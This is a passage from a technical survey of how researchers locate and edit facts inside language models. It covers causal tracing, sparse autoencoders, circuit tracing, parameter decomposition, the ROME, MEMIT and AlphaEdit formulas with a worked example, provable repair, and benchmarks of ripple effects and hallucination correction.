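Changing an answer is a fairly easy test, and choosing a better location to edit might matter more on a harder one. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mechanistic Unlearning* that causal tracing measures the wrong thing. It ranks parts of the network by their effect on the final answer, which favours the parts that extract a fact and put it into the requested form. Editing those parts may leave the fact in place, so the model can still use it when someone asks in another way. They wanted to edit the earlier step, where the model looks the fact up.

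To find this step, they used 1,567 basketball, baseball and football players to train simple classifiers, known as probes, to tell an athlete's sport from the model's activations at each layer. The researchers chose the feed-forward blocks in the layers where the probes' accuracy rose sharply, because the model was presumably adding the sport to its representation of the athlete there. A probe would not work for CounterFact, whose answers don't fall into a few categories, so the researchers first found the components that act directly on the answer, then the feed-forward blocks that most affect the answer through those components.

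They fine-tuned the model to give false answers by changing only the chosen weights, while also training it on other facts and ordinary text to limit the damage. They compared this with fine-tuning the whole model and with fine-tuning other sets of weights, including sets chosen by causal tracing and sets chosen at random. The sets were the same size, except for the whole model and a set containing every feed-forward block. They ran the experiments on Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B.

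When the researchers edited models to change the sports of 16 or 64 athletes, only the edits to the lookup layers carried over well to multiple-choice questions, where they produced the new answer more often than any other method by over 40 percentage points. The researchers then retrained each edited model on the true sports of half the edited athletes and tested it on the other half. This brought back as much as 63% of the old answers after edits guided by causal tracing, but only about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. The likely reason is that the edits guided by tracing mostly changed how the model processed the original sport in later layers, since probes found that the early layers still represented it almost perfectly.

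The advantage did not appear in every test. When the researchers edited the model to say that every player of one sport played golf, most choices of which weights to edit did about equally well. The relearning test was informative only for the smaller sets of athletes. This was because relearning could not undo any method's CounterFact edits, and because a model that relearns the sport of some basketball players will naturally tend to give the same answer for the rest.

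Guo and colleagues' results mostly agree with those of Hase and colleagues, although they present their work as a reply. They also found that causal tracing was no better than training the whole model, and sometimes worse. For the athletes, they edited the same layers for every athlete. Their results therefore support finding the right layers for a kind of fact, which is compatible with Hase and colleagues' finding that the layer matters far more than the individual trace. They also show that two edits that both give the new answer may differ in whether the old one is still there, so an editor should test more than the original prompt.

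### Parts that make up for each other

Another way to locate a behaviour is to switch parts off and see what the model can no longer do. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, reports that researchers can trace capabilities to particular attention heads and remove or modify those capabilities by disabling the heads. However, other parts may compensate for the disabled one, which researchers call self-repair.

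*The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers disabled one attention layer in models recalling facts, another made up for some of the loss. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training and so encourages networks to develop backups.

Self-repair makes a part look less important than it is. Suppose a head adds 2 points to the score for "Seattle", and later components add 1.5 points more than usual when it is disabled. Disabling the head then lowers the score by only 0.5, so a researcher who uses that drop to measure the head's contribution will underestimate it by three quarters.

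*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) reports the effect of disabling single attention heads in models of several families and sizes, on the full range of text the models had trained on. Later components compensated for the disabled head, but generally did not fully restore what it had directly contributed to the output. The amount of self-repair varied greatly from prompt to prompt, and on some prompts the later components restored more than the head had contributed. A researcher therefore cannot correct for self-repair by multiplying every measured drop by the same number.

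Part of the cause is that a transformer rescales the residual stream to a standard size before computing its final scores. Removing a head's contribution can make the total smaller, and the rescaling then enlarges everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda also found small groups of neurons that normally cancel some of what a head adds and cancel less of it when the head is missing. Neither mechanism requires the network to have a spare copy of the head.

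Disabling a head to remove a behaviour may therefore leave some of the behaviour in place. Causal tracing avoids this problem because it restores parts instead of disabling them, but the model does not necessarily need a part that can bring an answer back on its own.

### Dividing activations into features

Heads and layers are also large pieces, each of which contributes to many unrelated behaviours. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that divides activations more finely. Researchers train it to rebuild an activation vector x from one layer as a sum,

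x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

where each d is a fixed direction, called a feature, and almost all of the a's are zero on any one input. There can be far more features than neurons, so concepts in superposition may get separate features. The output is a list of the features active at each token. People or language models then label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

To check how much the features leave out, researchers can put the rebuilt vector back into the network and see how much worse its predictions become. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) cites a test on one layer of GPT-4 with an autoencoder of 16 million features. With the rebuilt activations, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as it had after 10% of its training. Most of the improvement in training comes early, so this drop is smaller than it sounds, but it came from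 replacing the activations at a single layer.

An autoencoder's features describe what is present at one point in the network, but not how it got there. Circuit tracing is meant to supply the missing steps. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a version developed at Anthropic, in which researchers train features to imitate the feed-forward blocks. Each feature responds to the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of the block at that layer and at every later one. Replacing the blocks with these features gives a "replacement model". The largest replacement for an 18-layer test model had 10 million features, and its most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of prompts, excluding those that the original got wrong or that were very easy for it.

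To explain one answer, the researchers add corrections that make the replacement model's output match the original's exactly on that prompt, and they hold the attention patterns fixed. They can then calculate how strongly each active feature contributes to every later one and draw the result as an attribution graph. For example, the model completed the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" lead to features that promote the first letter of each word in the right position, and these lead to the answer. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so the researchers remove the weaker ones. This typically cuts the number of nodes to a tenth and reduces the behaviour explained by 20%, though hundreds of nodes often remain.

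The corrections guarantee a matching answer, so a match is not evidence that the graph is right. Ameisen and colleagues instead changed features in the original model and checked whether later features and the output responded as the graph predicted. They generally changed in the predicted direction, but not always by the predicted amount. Researchers also measure how much of the influence on an answer passes through features and how much through the unexplained corrections. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) reports that, in a test on 100 prompts, 62% of the influence passed from the prompt to the answer through features alone, compared with about 58% for two older designs. A score that also gives partial credit to routes that include a correction was 90%.

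The original graphs hold the attention patterns fixed, so they show what information moved between words but not why the model moved it. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) extended the method to explain the attention patterns too.

A more basic problem for an editor is that the features belong to the replacement model, and the original network has no corresponding set of weights to change. A graph may show that a "say DAG" feature matters, but the editor still has to work out which of the original network's weights produce the same effect.

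### Dividing the weights

Parameter decomposition divides the weights themselves. In Bushnaq and colleagues' method, each weight matrix W becomes a sum of simple pieces,

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

where each piece responds to one direction, v, in its input and adds one direction, u, to its output. A second network learns to predict which pieces the model needs at each token. The training favours using few pieces, and it requires the output to stay roughly the same when the unneeded ones are weakened or switched off in any combination.

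"Any combination" matters because parts can hide one another's effects. If two parts push the answer in opposite directions, switching off either one would change it, but switching off both may not. An algorithm therefore searches during training for the combinations that do the most damage.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) had used an earlier version of the method to recover known mechanisms from toy models. The 2026 version divided a language model with four layers and 67 million weights into about 10,000 working pieces, of which the model used 205 per token on average. When the researchers allowed for more pieces, the number in use hardly changed, whereas the number of features like those used in circuit tracing kept increasing with the limit. This should help an editor avoid having to find dozens of narrow "goblin" features that are really one mechanism.

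The table shows how well the divided model predicted text, measured by how much of the original's training would give the same result.

| What the researchers ran | Training matched |
|---|---|
| All the pieces | 82% |
| The needed pieces, with the others weakened at random | 27% |
| Only the needed pieces | 8–12% |

Unlike the GPT-4 figure, these figures cover nearly all the model's weight matrices, but the model is tiny, so the two are hard to compare. A more serious problem is that an editor cannot assume a piece is safe to alter just because the method marks it as unneeded. After 20 steps, the search for damaging combinations had found ways to change the output moderately by switching off supposedly unneeded pieces. After 320 steps, the change was nearly 50 times as large.

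The list of responsible parts also depends heavily on how strictly researchers test it. After an opening angle bracket and the letters "u, v", the model gave the closing bracket a probability of 0.547. Bushnaq and colleagues found 14 pieces that could produce this answer with everything else switched off. When they required the answer to survive interference from the other pieces, the list grew to 158. In the original model, disabling one layer's attention outputs, which are on the longer list, cut the probability to 0.015. With the unlisted pieces switched off, as in the first test, disabling the same outputs made almost no difference, so that test would have missed parts the original model depends on.

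Bushnaq and colleagues also tried an edit, which tests more directly whether locating a behaviour helps to change it. They wanted the model to turn every emoticon into a surprised face, by predicting "o" after the opening colon or similar character, without affecting colons elsewhere. They found six pieces of one matrix that responded mainly to the start of an emoticon, and rewrote one by hand so that it promoted "o". The edit worked, with some side effects. For comparison, they trained a small change to the same matrix using LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains relatively few parameters. With 10 examples, LoRA disturbed the model's predictions less than the hand edit did in the text around emoticons, but more in other text. With 947 examples, it did better than the hand edit on both.

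The researchers say that they picked an easy case, since the model had a few pieces devoted almost entirely to emoticons. Even there, knowing which piece to change did not give them the best way to change it. The decomposition was still useful for deciding where to intervene, because the researchers used the piece they had found to choose both the matrix and the training examples for LoRA. Gradient descent then computed a better change than people could write by hand.

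## How a small weight edit is computed

People rarely write new weights by hand, as Bushnaq and colleagues did for the emoticons. ROME and the methods based on it calculate them in two stages. Gradient descent finds what one layer would have to output for the model to give the new answer, and a formula then finds a weight change that produces this output.

### A layer as a memory

If k is the list of a feed-forward block's activations at one token, and W is the matrix made of its units' columns of weights, the block's output is

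v = Wk.

Locate-then-edit methods treat the weight matrix W as a memory that stores the value v under the key k. In GPT-2 small, k has 3,072 numbers, v has 768, and W has about 2.4 million weights. When the model processes "The Space Needle", the key is the MLP block's hidden activations at the last token of the name. The value is what the block adds to the residual stream there, which may include the information that the building is in Seattle.

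Meng and colleagues treat the whole pattern of activations as the key, although a single unit also looks like a small memory. An editor can therefore store a new fact without finding a unit devoted to it, but all the facts share the same weights. If every key were at right angles to every other, an editor could change one value without affecting the rest. But each key has 3,072 numbers, so at most 3,072 keys can be at right angles to one another, and a language model processes far more names than that. Real keys therefore overlap, and a change meant for one also affects others.

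### Choosing the key and the new value

Suppose an editor wants the model to place the Space Needle in Paris. The activations at the end of the name depend partly on the text before it, so Meng and colleagues put each of 50 short random passages in front of the name and average the resulting activations to get the key, k∗.

The editor also needs a value that will make the model answer "Paris". Nobody knows in advance what that vector looks like, so gradient descent searches for it while the weights stay fixed. A program replaces the block's output at the last token of the name with a trial vector z, runs the rest of the network, and adjusts z to reduce

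−log P("Paris" after the prompt) + D,

averaged over the random passages. The first term falls as "Paris" becomes more probable. D measures how far the model's predictions after "Space Needle is a" have moved from the original ones, and it discourages changes to what kind of thing the model takes the Space Needle to be. The best z becomes the new value, v∗.

The editor needs something like D because the key contains no information about the question. These models process text from left to right, so if a prompt begins with the name, the activations at the name's last token are the same whether the prompt goes on to ask about the city, the height or the architect. The edit replaces everything that this layer adds for the Space Needle, and D protects the answer to only one other prompt. The search also accepts any v∗ that makes the later layers output "Paris", even if it doesn't resemble what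 the layer adds for buildings that really are in Paris.

### The rank-one edit

Many matrices would map k∗ to v∗. ROME picks the one that least disturbs the outputs for other keys. Let the columns of K be those other keys, and let Δ be the change to W. The problem is to

minimise ‖ΔK‖² subject to (W + Δ)k∗ = v∗,

where ‖ ‖² is the sum of the squares of a matrix's entries. The standard method for minimising under a constraint introduces an unknown vector Λ and gives

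ΔC = Λk∗ᵀ, where C = KKᵀ,

so Δ = Λ(C⁻¹k∗)ᵀ. Putting this into the constraint determines Λ, and the edited matrix is

W + (v∗ − Wk∗)(C⁻¹k∗)ᵀ / (k∗ᵀC⁻¹k∗).

The vector v∗ − Wk∗ is the residual, the difference between the wanted output and the current one. The change to W is a column multiplied by a row, which makes it a rank-one matrix. Such an edit is small in overall size, but it generally alters every weight in the matrix. In GPT-2 small, 3,840 numbers would fully specify the change to all 2.4 million weights.

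C summarises the keys to preserve. Nobody has a list of the keys for everything a model knows, so Meng and colleagues estimate C once, from activations on a sample of Wikipedia text, and reuse it for every edit. C is large in the directions that ordinary text uses heavily, and multiplying by C⁻¹ reduces the change in those directions. This step failed on OPT-13B, where the matrix had no inverse.

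The formula also predicts the side effects within the layer. For any other key k, the output moves by

(k∗ᵀC⁻¹k / k∗ᵀC⁻¹k∗) × (v∗ − Wk∗).

Before making an edit, an editor can calculate how it will change the layer's output, at least for the keys they think to check. It is much harder to predict what the later layers will do with the altered output.

### A worked example

Real keys have thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the trade-off. Let W and C both be the identity matrix, so that every key is its own value and no direction is in heavier use than another. Let k∗ = (1, 0) and v∗ = (0, 1). The current output for k∗ is (1, 0), so the residual is (−1, 1). The denominator is 1, and the change is

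Δ = (−1, 1)ᵀ(1, 0),

a matrix with rows (−1, 0) and (1, 0). The edited matrix has rows (0, 0) and (1, 1), and it maps k∗ to (0, 1) as required.

An unrelated key, (0.6, 0.8), has an overlap of 0.6 with k∗, so its output moves by 0.6 times the residual, from (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 1.4).

An editor could require that the key (0.6, 0.8) keep its output exactly. The editor must then replace the row (1, 0) in the change with a row p whose product with k∗ is 1 and whose product with (0.6, 0.8) is 0. The only such row is (1, −0.75). Its length is 1.25, so the whole change is 1.25 times as large as before.

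| Key | Original output | After the plain edit | After the edit that protects (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited key | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.4) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.75, 0.25) |

The plain edit left the layer's output for the key (0, 1) unchanged, but the protective edit changes it. With only two dimensions, the edit can't avoid affecting both this key and the protected one. A real layer has thousands of dimensions, so an editor can protect many keys before using up the directions available for the edit.

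In general, protecting one key exactly makes the change larger by a factor of 1/sin θ, where θ is the angle between that key and k∗. The cosine here is 0.6, so the sine is 0.8 and the factor is 1.25. If the cosine were 0.98, the factor would be about 5. Separating two subjects whose names produce nearly the same activations therefore takes a much larger change, which is more likely to disturb something else.

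### Many edits at once

ROME makes one edit at a time. MEMIT, from the same group, calculates thousands together. Let K₁ hold the new keys, V₁ the values they should have, and K₀ the keys to preserve. MEMIT finds the change that minimises

‖(W + Δ)K₁ − V₁‖² + λ‖ΔK₀‖².

The first term measures how far the edits fall short, the second measures how far the preserved outputs move, and λ sets the balance between them. Setting the derivative to zero gives

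Δ = RK₁ᵀ(K₁K₁ᵀ + λC)⁻¹,

where R = V₁ − WK₁ holds the residuals and C is now K₀K₀ᵀ.

For a single edit, this simplifies to ROME's formula with λ added to the denominator, so MEMIT makes the same change but smaller. With λ = 1 in the worked example, the output for k∗ moves only halfway, to (0.5, 0.5), and the disturbance to every other key is also halved. When there are many edits, some may conflict, as when two nearly identical keys need very different values. MEMIT can then leave both outputs slightly wrong instead of making a huge change to separate them.

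AlphaEdit puts preservation first. It allows only changes that act on directions the preserved keys do not use. If P is the matrix that keeps the part of a vector lying in those unused directions and removes the rest, then PK₀ = 0. AlphaEdit writes the change as ΔP, so the output for a preserved key k stays at

(W + ΔP)k = Wk + ΔPk = Wk.

Applied to the worked example with (0.6, 0.8) as the only preserved key, this gives the same protective edit as before.

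In practice, as *BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) points out, ordinary text usually uses every direction in a layer at least slightly, so AlphaEdit has to treat rarely used directions as free. It sets any singular value of C (a measure of how heavily a direction is used) to zero if it falls below a threshold such as 0.02. Each edit therefore disturbs the preserved outputs a little, and the disturbance grows over a long run of edits. *BetaEdit* keeps AlphaEdit's restriction and restores MEMIT's penalty so that the calculation takes the remaining disturbance into account.

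Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, derive all three methods from one objective with two coefficients:

λ₁‖(W + Δ)K₁ − V₁‖² + λ₂‖ΔK₀‖².

With ordinary values of both coefficients, the solution is MEMIT's. If λ₁ grows without limit, any shortfall in an edit becomes intolerable, and the solution becomes

Δ = R(K₁ᵀC⁻¹K₁)⁻¹K₁ᵀC⁻¹,

which is ROME's formula when K₁ holds a single key. If λ₂ grows without limit instead, any disturbance to a preserved key becomes intolerable, and the solution becomes AlphaEdit's. Only the ratio of the coefficients matters, since doubling both leaves the best change the same.

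The AlphaEdit result assumes that the preserved keys leave some directions free. If they leave none, the only edit that disturbs nothing is zero. In the worked example, where C is the identity, raising λ₂ shrinks the edit towards zero. AlphaEdit's approximate version of P avoids this problem by treating some disturbance as zero.

These methods differ mainly in what they give up when new and old keys conflict. If the new keys lie in unused directions, an editor can satisfy both terms exactly and the ratio makes no difference. The objective covers only one layer's outputs and takes the new values as given, so a poor choice of layer or of v∗ will produce a poor edit at any setting.

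### Editors that learn to predict the change

Fine-tuning on one new fact also produces a change to W. At a single token, the gradient of the loss is a column multiplied by a row,

gkᵀ,

where k is the key and g measures how the loss responds to each number in the block's output. Subtracting a multiple of this matrix makes the new answer more likely, whatever it does to other answers.

MEND uses a second network that, as Meng and colleagues describe it, learns to transform the raw gradient's column and row into a better update. After researchers train this network on many example edits, it can predict the weight change for a new fact without a separate search for v∗. Such editors depend heavily on their training. On zsRE, a collection of ordinary questions and answers, MEND's success rate on GPT-2 XL was 75.9% after general training and 99.4% after training on similar questions. The version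 trained on similar questions also beat ROME on reworded questions.

The results on CounterFact were less encouraging. The table gives the scores for GPT-2 XL. Meng and colleagues counted an edit as successful if the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one, even if another answer was more probable still. The last column gives the share of prompts about similar subjects, such as other buildings in Seattle, for which the old answer is still right and the model still gave it the higher probability.

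| Method | Success rate | Generality | Similar subjects still right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning one layer, with a limit on the change | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| MEND, general training | 99.1% | 65.4% | 37.9% |
| MEND, trained on CounterFact | 100.0% | 97.0% | 5.5% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Training MEND on CounterFact made its edits generalize much better, but the edited model lost almost all its correct answers about similar subjects. For example, Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to say that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine. After MEND's edit, the model also said that Robert Millikan, another physicist, worked in medicine. After ROME's edit, it still gave its original, incorrect answer that Millikan worked in astronomy.

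Meng and colleagues created both ROME and CounterFact, so the comparison may favour their method. Several newer editors also follow MEND's approach. Among those that Liu and colleagues list, MALMEN is for large numbers of edits and RLEdit uses reinforcement learning to handle long runs of them. But an owner who turns to a learned editor because nobody can read the original network is now relying on a second network that nobody can read either. (Other editors, including the one that Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe in *REPAIR*, store changes in a side memory outside the original weights.)

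### Changes that come with a proof

ROME's formula guarantees that the edited matrix maps k∗ to v∗, but k∗ is an average, and the activations in a real prompt will differ from it, so the editor still has to test whether the model says "Paris". In provable repair, the editor instead lists some inputs and the outputs they should have, and an algorithm finds a small weight change that is certain to produce those outputs.

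Computing a small weight edit is difficult even for simple networks. Many use units that pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero. Changing a weight alters how much the active units contribute to the output, but it can also switch units on or off, so the output may not respond simply to the change. Finding a suitable change to even one layer is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

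In *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021) give the network two copies of its weights. The original copy determines which units are on. The second determines what those units add, and the editor may change only this copy. For any given input, the output is then a linear function of the changes to one layer.

One of their examples is a network with one input and three hidden units. It outputs −0.5 for the input 0.5, and −1 for the input 1.5. The repaired network should output something between −1 and −0.8 for 0.5, and between −0.2 and 0 for 1.5. Let a and b be the changes to the weights leading into the second and third units, and c the change to a constant added in the third. Then

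output for 0.5 = −0.5 − 0.5a

output for 1.5 = −1 − 1.5a + 1.5b + c.

Under the first requirement, a must be at least 0.6. With a = 0.6, setting b to about 1.13 and leaving c at zero gives outputs of −0.8 and −0.2, and no smaller total change meets all the requirements. Finding the smallest change that satisfies a list of linear conditions is a linear programming problem, which ordinary software solves efficiently. If no change to the chosen layer would work, the software can prove that too. Gradient descent cannot provide such a proof, because a failed run might have succeeded with different settings.

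The method can also cover infinitely many inputs. A network of these units divides any region of inputs into pieces, and its output is linear within each piece. If the output meets the conditions at a piece's corners, it meets them everywhere inside, so the algorithm needs to repair only the corners. Sotoudeh and Thakur could compute the pieces only for lines and planes of inputs.

| Network | Weights | What the repair guaranteed | Effect on other inputs |
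|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet, for photographs | 727,626 | The right label for 752 photographs, most of them misclassified before | Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 5.3 points |
| A classifier of handwritten digits | 88,010 | The right label at every point on 100 lines, each running from a clear image to a foggy one | Accuracy on clear digits fell by 2.4 points and on foggy ones rose by 42.9 |
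| An aircraft collision-avoidance network | 13,350 | Obedience to a safety rule throughout 10 planes of inputs | No errors on 5,466 inputs that were right before |

The photograph repair took less than ten minutes, and for two of the ten layers the software proved that no repair existed. Fine-tuning SqueezeNet on the same photographs lowered its accuracy by 13 to 15 points. On the digits, however, fine-tuning with well-chosen settings raised accuracy on foggy images by 60 points and lowered it by only 3.2 points on clear ones, so a repair proven to work on the listed inputs is not necessarily better than fine-tuning on other inputs.

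Size was a problem even at this scale. Sotoudeh and Thakur did not repair the first layer of the digit network because doing so would have involved more variables than the software could handle. One feed-forward matrix in GPT-2 small has more than three times as many weights as all of SqueezeNet.

Later researchers edited larger networks by changing a smaller part of the network or proving a narrower property. In *Provable Repair of Vision Transformers*, Nawas, Tao and Thakur (2024) edit only the last layer of transformers that classify images. The final scores are linear in that layer's weights, so the method doesn't need a second copy of the network. They repaired these models for thousands of images at once and found that the edits did very little harm to other images, while edits to older network designs did more.

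*Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks Using Parametric Linear Relaxation* (Tao and Thakur, 2024) describes a method that handles whole regions without computing every piece. It calculates upper and lower limits on the network's output over the region, in terms of the new weights, and then looks for weights that keep those limits within the allowed range. Tao and Thakur used it on image classifiers and on versions of BERT, an early language model, that judge whether a text is positive or negative. The goal was local robustness, meaning that the classification stays the same when the input changes slightly.

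*Provable Gradient Editing of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao and Thakur, 2025) extended the same researchers' earlier work on provable editing to the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 language models. The method constrains the models' gradients, which show how strongly the output responds to each part of the input. An owner who wants a chatbot to stop saying something would instead need a guarantee about its answers.

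Weight changes can still affect inputs far from the ones in the proof. Fu (2024), in *Neural network editing*, instead removes a fault by changing the network's function only in a limited region of inputs. This works something like an "if" statement in a program, but the editor still has to define the region.

### Why a proof does not cover a behaviour described in words

To use any of these methods, the editor has to express the wanted behaviour as inputs and conditions on the outputs. Even a formal safety rule may have to be simplified to fit this form. The rule for the collision-avoidance network covered a five-dimensional region and allowed either of two instructions to the pilot. Sotoudeh and Thakur could handle neither feature, so they repaired ten flat slices of the region and chose in advance one of the two instructions for each point. They also tested 5,466 inputs outside these slices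 on which the original network broke the rule, and the repaired network still broke it on 290.

Some social aims can be restated as conditions that software can check. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) does this for individual discrimination, such as a model giving two people different results when they differ only in sex. The repair method calculates the range of outputs over a defined set of inputs around an example. The check is possible because people had already specified which inputs to compare when they defined individual discrimination.

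The obvious region for text is a small neighbourhood around the vectors that represent a prompt, but nearly all the points in it correspond to no text. A reworded question usually contains different tokens, and often a different number of them, so it lies outside the region even though a person would consider it the same question.

In the case of OpenAI's goblins, an editor could list 10,000 prompts and require that "goblin" never be the most probable next token after any of them. Any other token could take first place, so the editor would have to pick, for each prompt, one token that must score higher than "goblin", as Sotoudeh and Thakur picked one instruction for each point. The conditions on the model's scores would then be linear, and a method that edits the last layer could in principle find a change that provably meets them, or show that no change to that layer does. The proof would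 not cover prompts outside the list. OpenAI also still wanted goblins where they were relevant, and nobody knows how to write that requirement as a condition on vectors.

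## Whether an edited model has taken in the change

A model edited to say that the Space Needle is in Paris may use the new location when answering other questions, or it may have changed its answer to only one. Testers can find out by asking about things that follow from the edit, such as which country the tower is in and whether tourists in Seattle can visit it. Testing only the original question and a few rewordings will not show whether the model's other answers have changed to match.

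### What should follow from one new fact

In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) call these further changes ripple effects. One of their made-up edits gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. They test the edited model with six kinds of question.

| What the question tests | Example | Right answer after the edit |
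|---|---|---|
| Logic | Who is Nicholas Carminowe's sibling? | Prince |
| A further step from the new answer | What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | Carminowe's profession |
| A step before the edited fact | Who is the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Nicholas Carminowe |
| Another name for the subject | Who is the sibling of Prince Roger Nelson? | Nicholas Carminowe |
| Other correct answers | Which sibling of Prince is not Nicholas Carminowe? | Tyka Nelson |
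| Other facts about the subject | Who is Prince's mother? | The same as before |

Cohen and colleagues tested ROME on four models with between 1.5 billion and 20 billion weights, and MEMIT and MEND on some of the same models. They made the test easier by counting only edits that had changed the answer to the original question, and by leaving out questions that depended on something the model did not know, such as Carminowe's profession. Average accuracy was still only 38% to 66%.

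The editors were at least 87% accurate in every setting when the question used another name for the subject. On GPT-2 XL, however, ROME averaged 27% on the logic questions and 38% on each of the two kinds of multi-step question. It also averaged 38% on questions about other facts about the subject, although GPT-2 XL had answered all of them correctly before the edit. ROME is prone to this kind of failure because it uses the same key for Prince whatever the question.

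When an edit failed to update a related fact, it usually still disturbed it, so the model did not give the old answer either. Cohen and colleagues examined 200 of ROME's failures on LLaMA, a model with 7 billion weights. The model gave the old answer in 20.5% of them, avoided answering in 45%, and gave a wrong or irrelevant answer in the rest.

To check whether these failures only showed that the models were bad at reasoning, Cohen and colleagues left the weights unchanged and put the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that". On edits to randomly chosen facts, LLaMA averaged 82.5% this way, compared with 48.7% after ROME's edits. The two scores cover slightly different questions, because each method was judged only on its own successful edits, but the gap is large. It suggests that LLaMA could work out many of the consequences when it read the fact, and that ROME had not stored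 the fact in a form that the rest of the network could use in the same way.

### When nobody can say what should follow

A ripple test needs a right answer, and Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that there often isn't one. Suppose an editor makes a model state that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. They could both be American, both Canadian or both from a third country, and the edit doesn't determine which. Similarly, an edit stating that the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street doesn't determine where the prime minister lives instead.

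Philosophers have worked for decades on how a rational person should revise their beliefs without agreeing on a general answer, partly because the right revision depends on what else the person believes. An editing method also supplies much less context than a person would normally have. A person told that the Space Needle is in London can ask who said so and whether the tower has moved, but a network usually gets only a prompt and a new answer.

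This argument weakens some ripple tests more than others. Cohen and colleagues suggest that moving Rome from Italy to France should change the language spoken in Rome, but borders can move without people changing their language. The logic questions are harder to dismiss, because anyone who is Prince's sibling must have Prince as a sibling. The argument also matters less when an edit corrects a mistake, because the facts of the real world then determine what else should change, even if nobody can list all of it.

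Hase and colleagues also built an artificial world in which they could calculate the correct consequences of an edit. They trained a network with 83 million weights on generated sentences about people and places, in which some facts made others more likely, such as where a person studied affecting their probable occupation. A separate statistical model calculated what an ideally rational reader of the same sentences would conclude after each edit.

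The researchers edited the network by fine-tuning it with a rank-one LoRA update. The edited network gave the new answer to the edited prompt every time. But when the edit should have changed the most likely answer to a related question, the network gave the right answer only 1% of the time. For example, after an edit to where Grace Stone Coates had studied, her most likely occupation should have changed from Hollywood producer to politician, but it did not.

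The network was tiny, and it had not learned the meaning of words such as "not" even before the edits. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that a larger model might do better. Still, their result shows that editing methods can fail even when the correct consequences of an edit are precisely defined, so vague tests cannot explain all the failures.

### Correcting real mistakes

Most editing experiments install false statements, but a model's owners will usually want to correct errors. Success on older question sets does not show that an editing method can do this, because the model may already have answered many of the questions correctly. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?*, found that Llama2-7B scored between 37% and 61% on three popular sets before editing.

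They therefore built HalluEditBench from questions that each model had answered wrongly, so that every score on the original questions started at zero. They sampled about 2,000 errors from each of three models: Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B and Mistral-v0.3-7B. For example, a model with old information may answer "Who is the Chief Scientist of OpenAI?" with Ilya Sutskever instead of Jakub Pachocki.

FT-M, a form of fine-tuning, had scored almost 100% on the older collections, but on HalluEditBench it corrected only about 60% of the errors in Llama2-7B and Mistral. MEMIT's score dropped by a similar amount. ROME did better than both, and LoRA did better still. The two most successful methods did not change the original weights. One put the new fact in the prompt, and the other, GRACE, stored it in a separate memory.

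Correcting a model's answer to one question did little to improve its answers to other questions about the same fact. Huang and colleagues reworded the question, reversed it, and asked it in yes-or-no and multiple-choice form. Every method except putting the fact in the prompt either improved scores on these versions slightly or made them worse. The unedited models had already answered some of these versions correctly, so a model can be wrong about a fact when asked one way and right when asked another.

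The results were worse on multi-step questions, where most of the edited models did worse than the unedited ones. For example, when OpenAI's chief scientist changes from Sutskever to Pachocki, the answer to "Where is the Chief Scientist of OpenAI born?" should change from Russia to Poland. As Huang and colleagues suggest, the unedited models had probably memorized some of the answers without working through the steps, and editing one step gave the models no reliable way to produce the new answer.

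### Answers tied to a name

An edited model could score well on the original question by learning to produce a certain word whenever a certain name appears, whatever the question asks. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, tested for this shortcut with negation. One edit makes a model state that the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux is English instead of French. The model is then given the prompt "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not", which it should no longer complete with "English".

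They tested nine locate-then-edit methods, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit, on Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They also reversed the edit by installing the statement that her mother tongue is *not* English. The table shows how often Llama gave the target word, such as "English", after MEMIT edits on four collections of facts.

| Statement installed | End of the test prompt | CounterFact | zsRE | MQuAKE | Wiki-Counterfact |
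|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "is English" | "is" | 98.2% | 95.5% | 96.7% | 77.5% |
| "is English" | "is not" | 69.4% | 87.0% | 60.0% | 6.2% |
| "is not English" | "is not" | 97.8% | 94.8% | 95.6% | 73.7% |
| "is not English" | "is" | 81.5% | 83.5% | 79.0% | 43.6% |

On CounterFact, the model usually gave Darrieux's language as English even after an edit to the contrary. These methods act at the end of the name, before the model reaches "is" or "is not", and nothing in the calculation pushes the later layers to use the "not".

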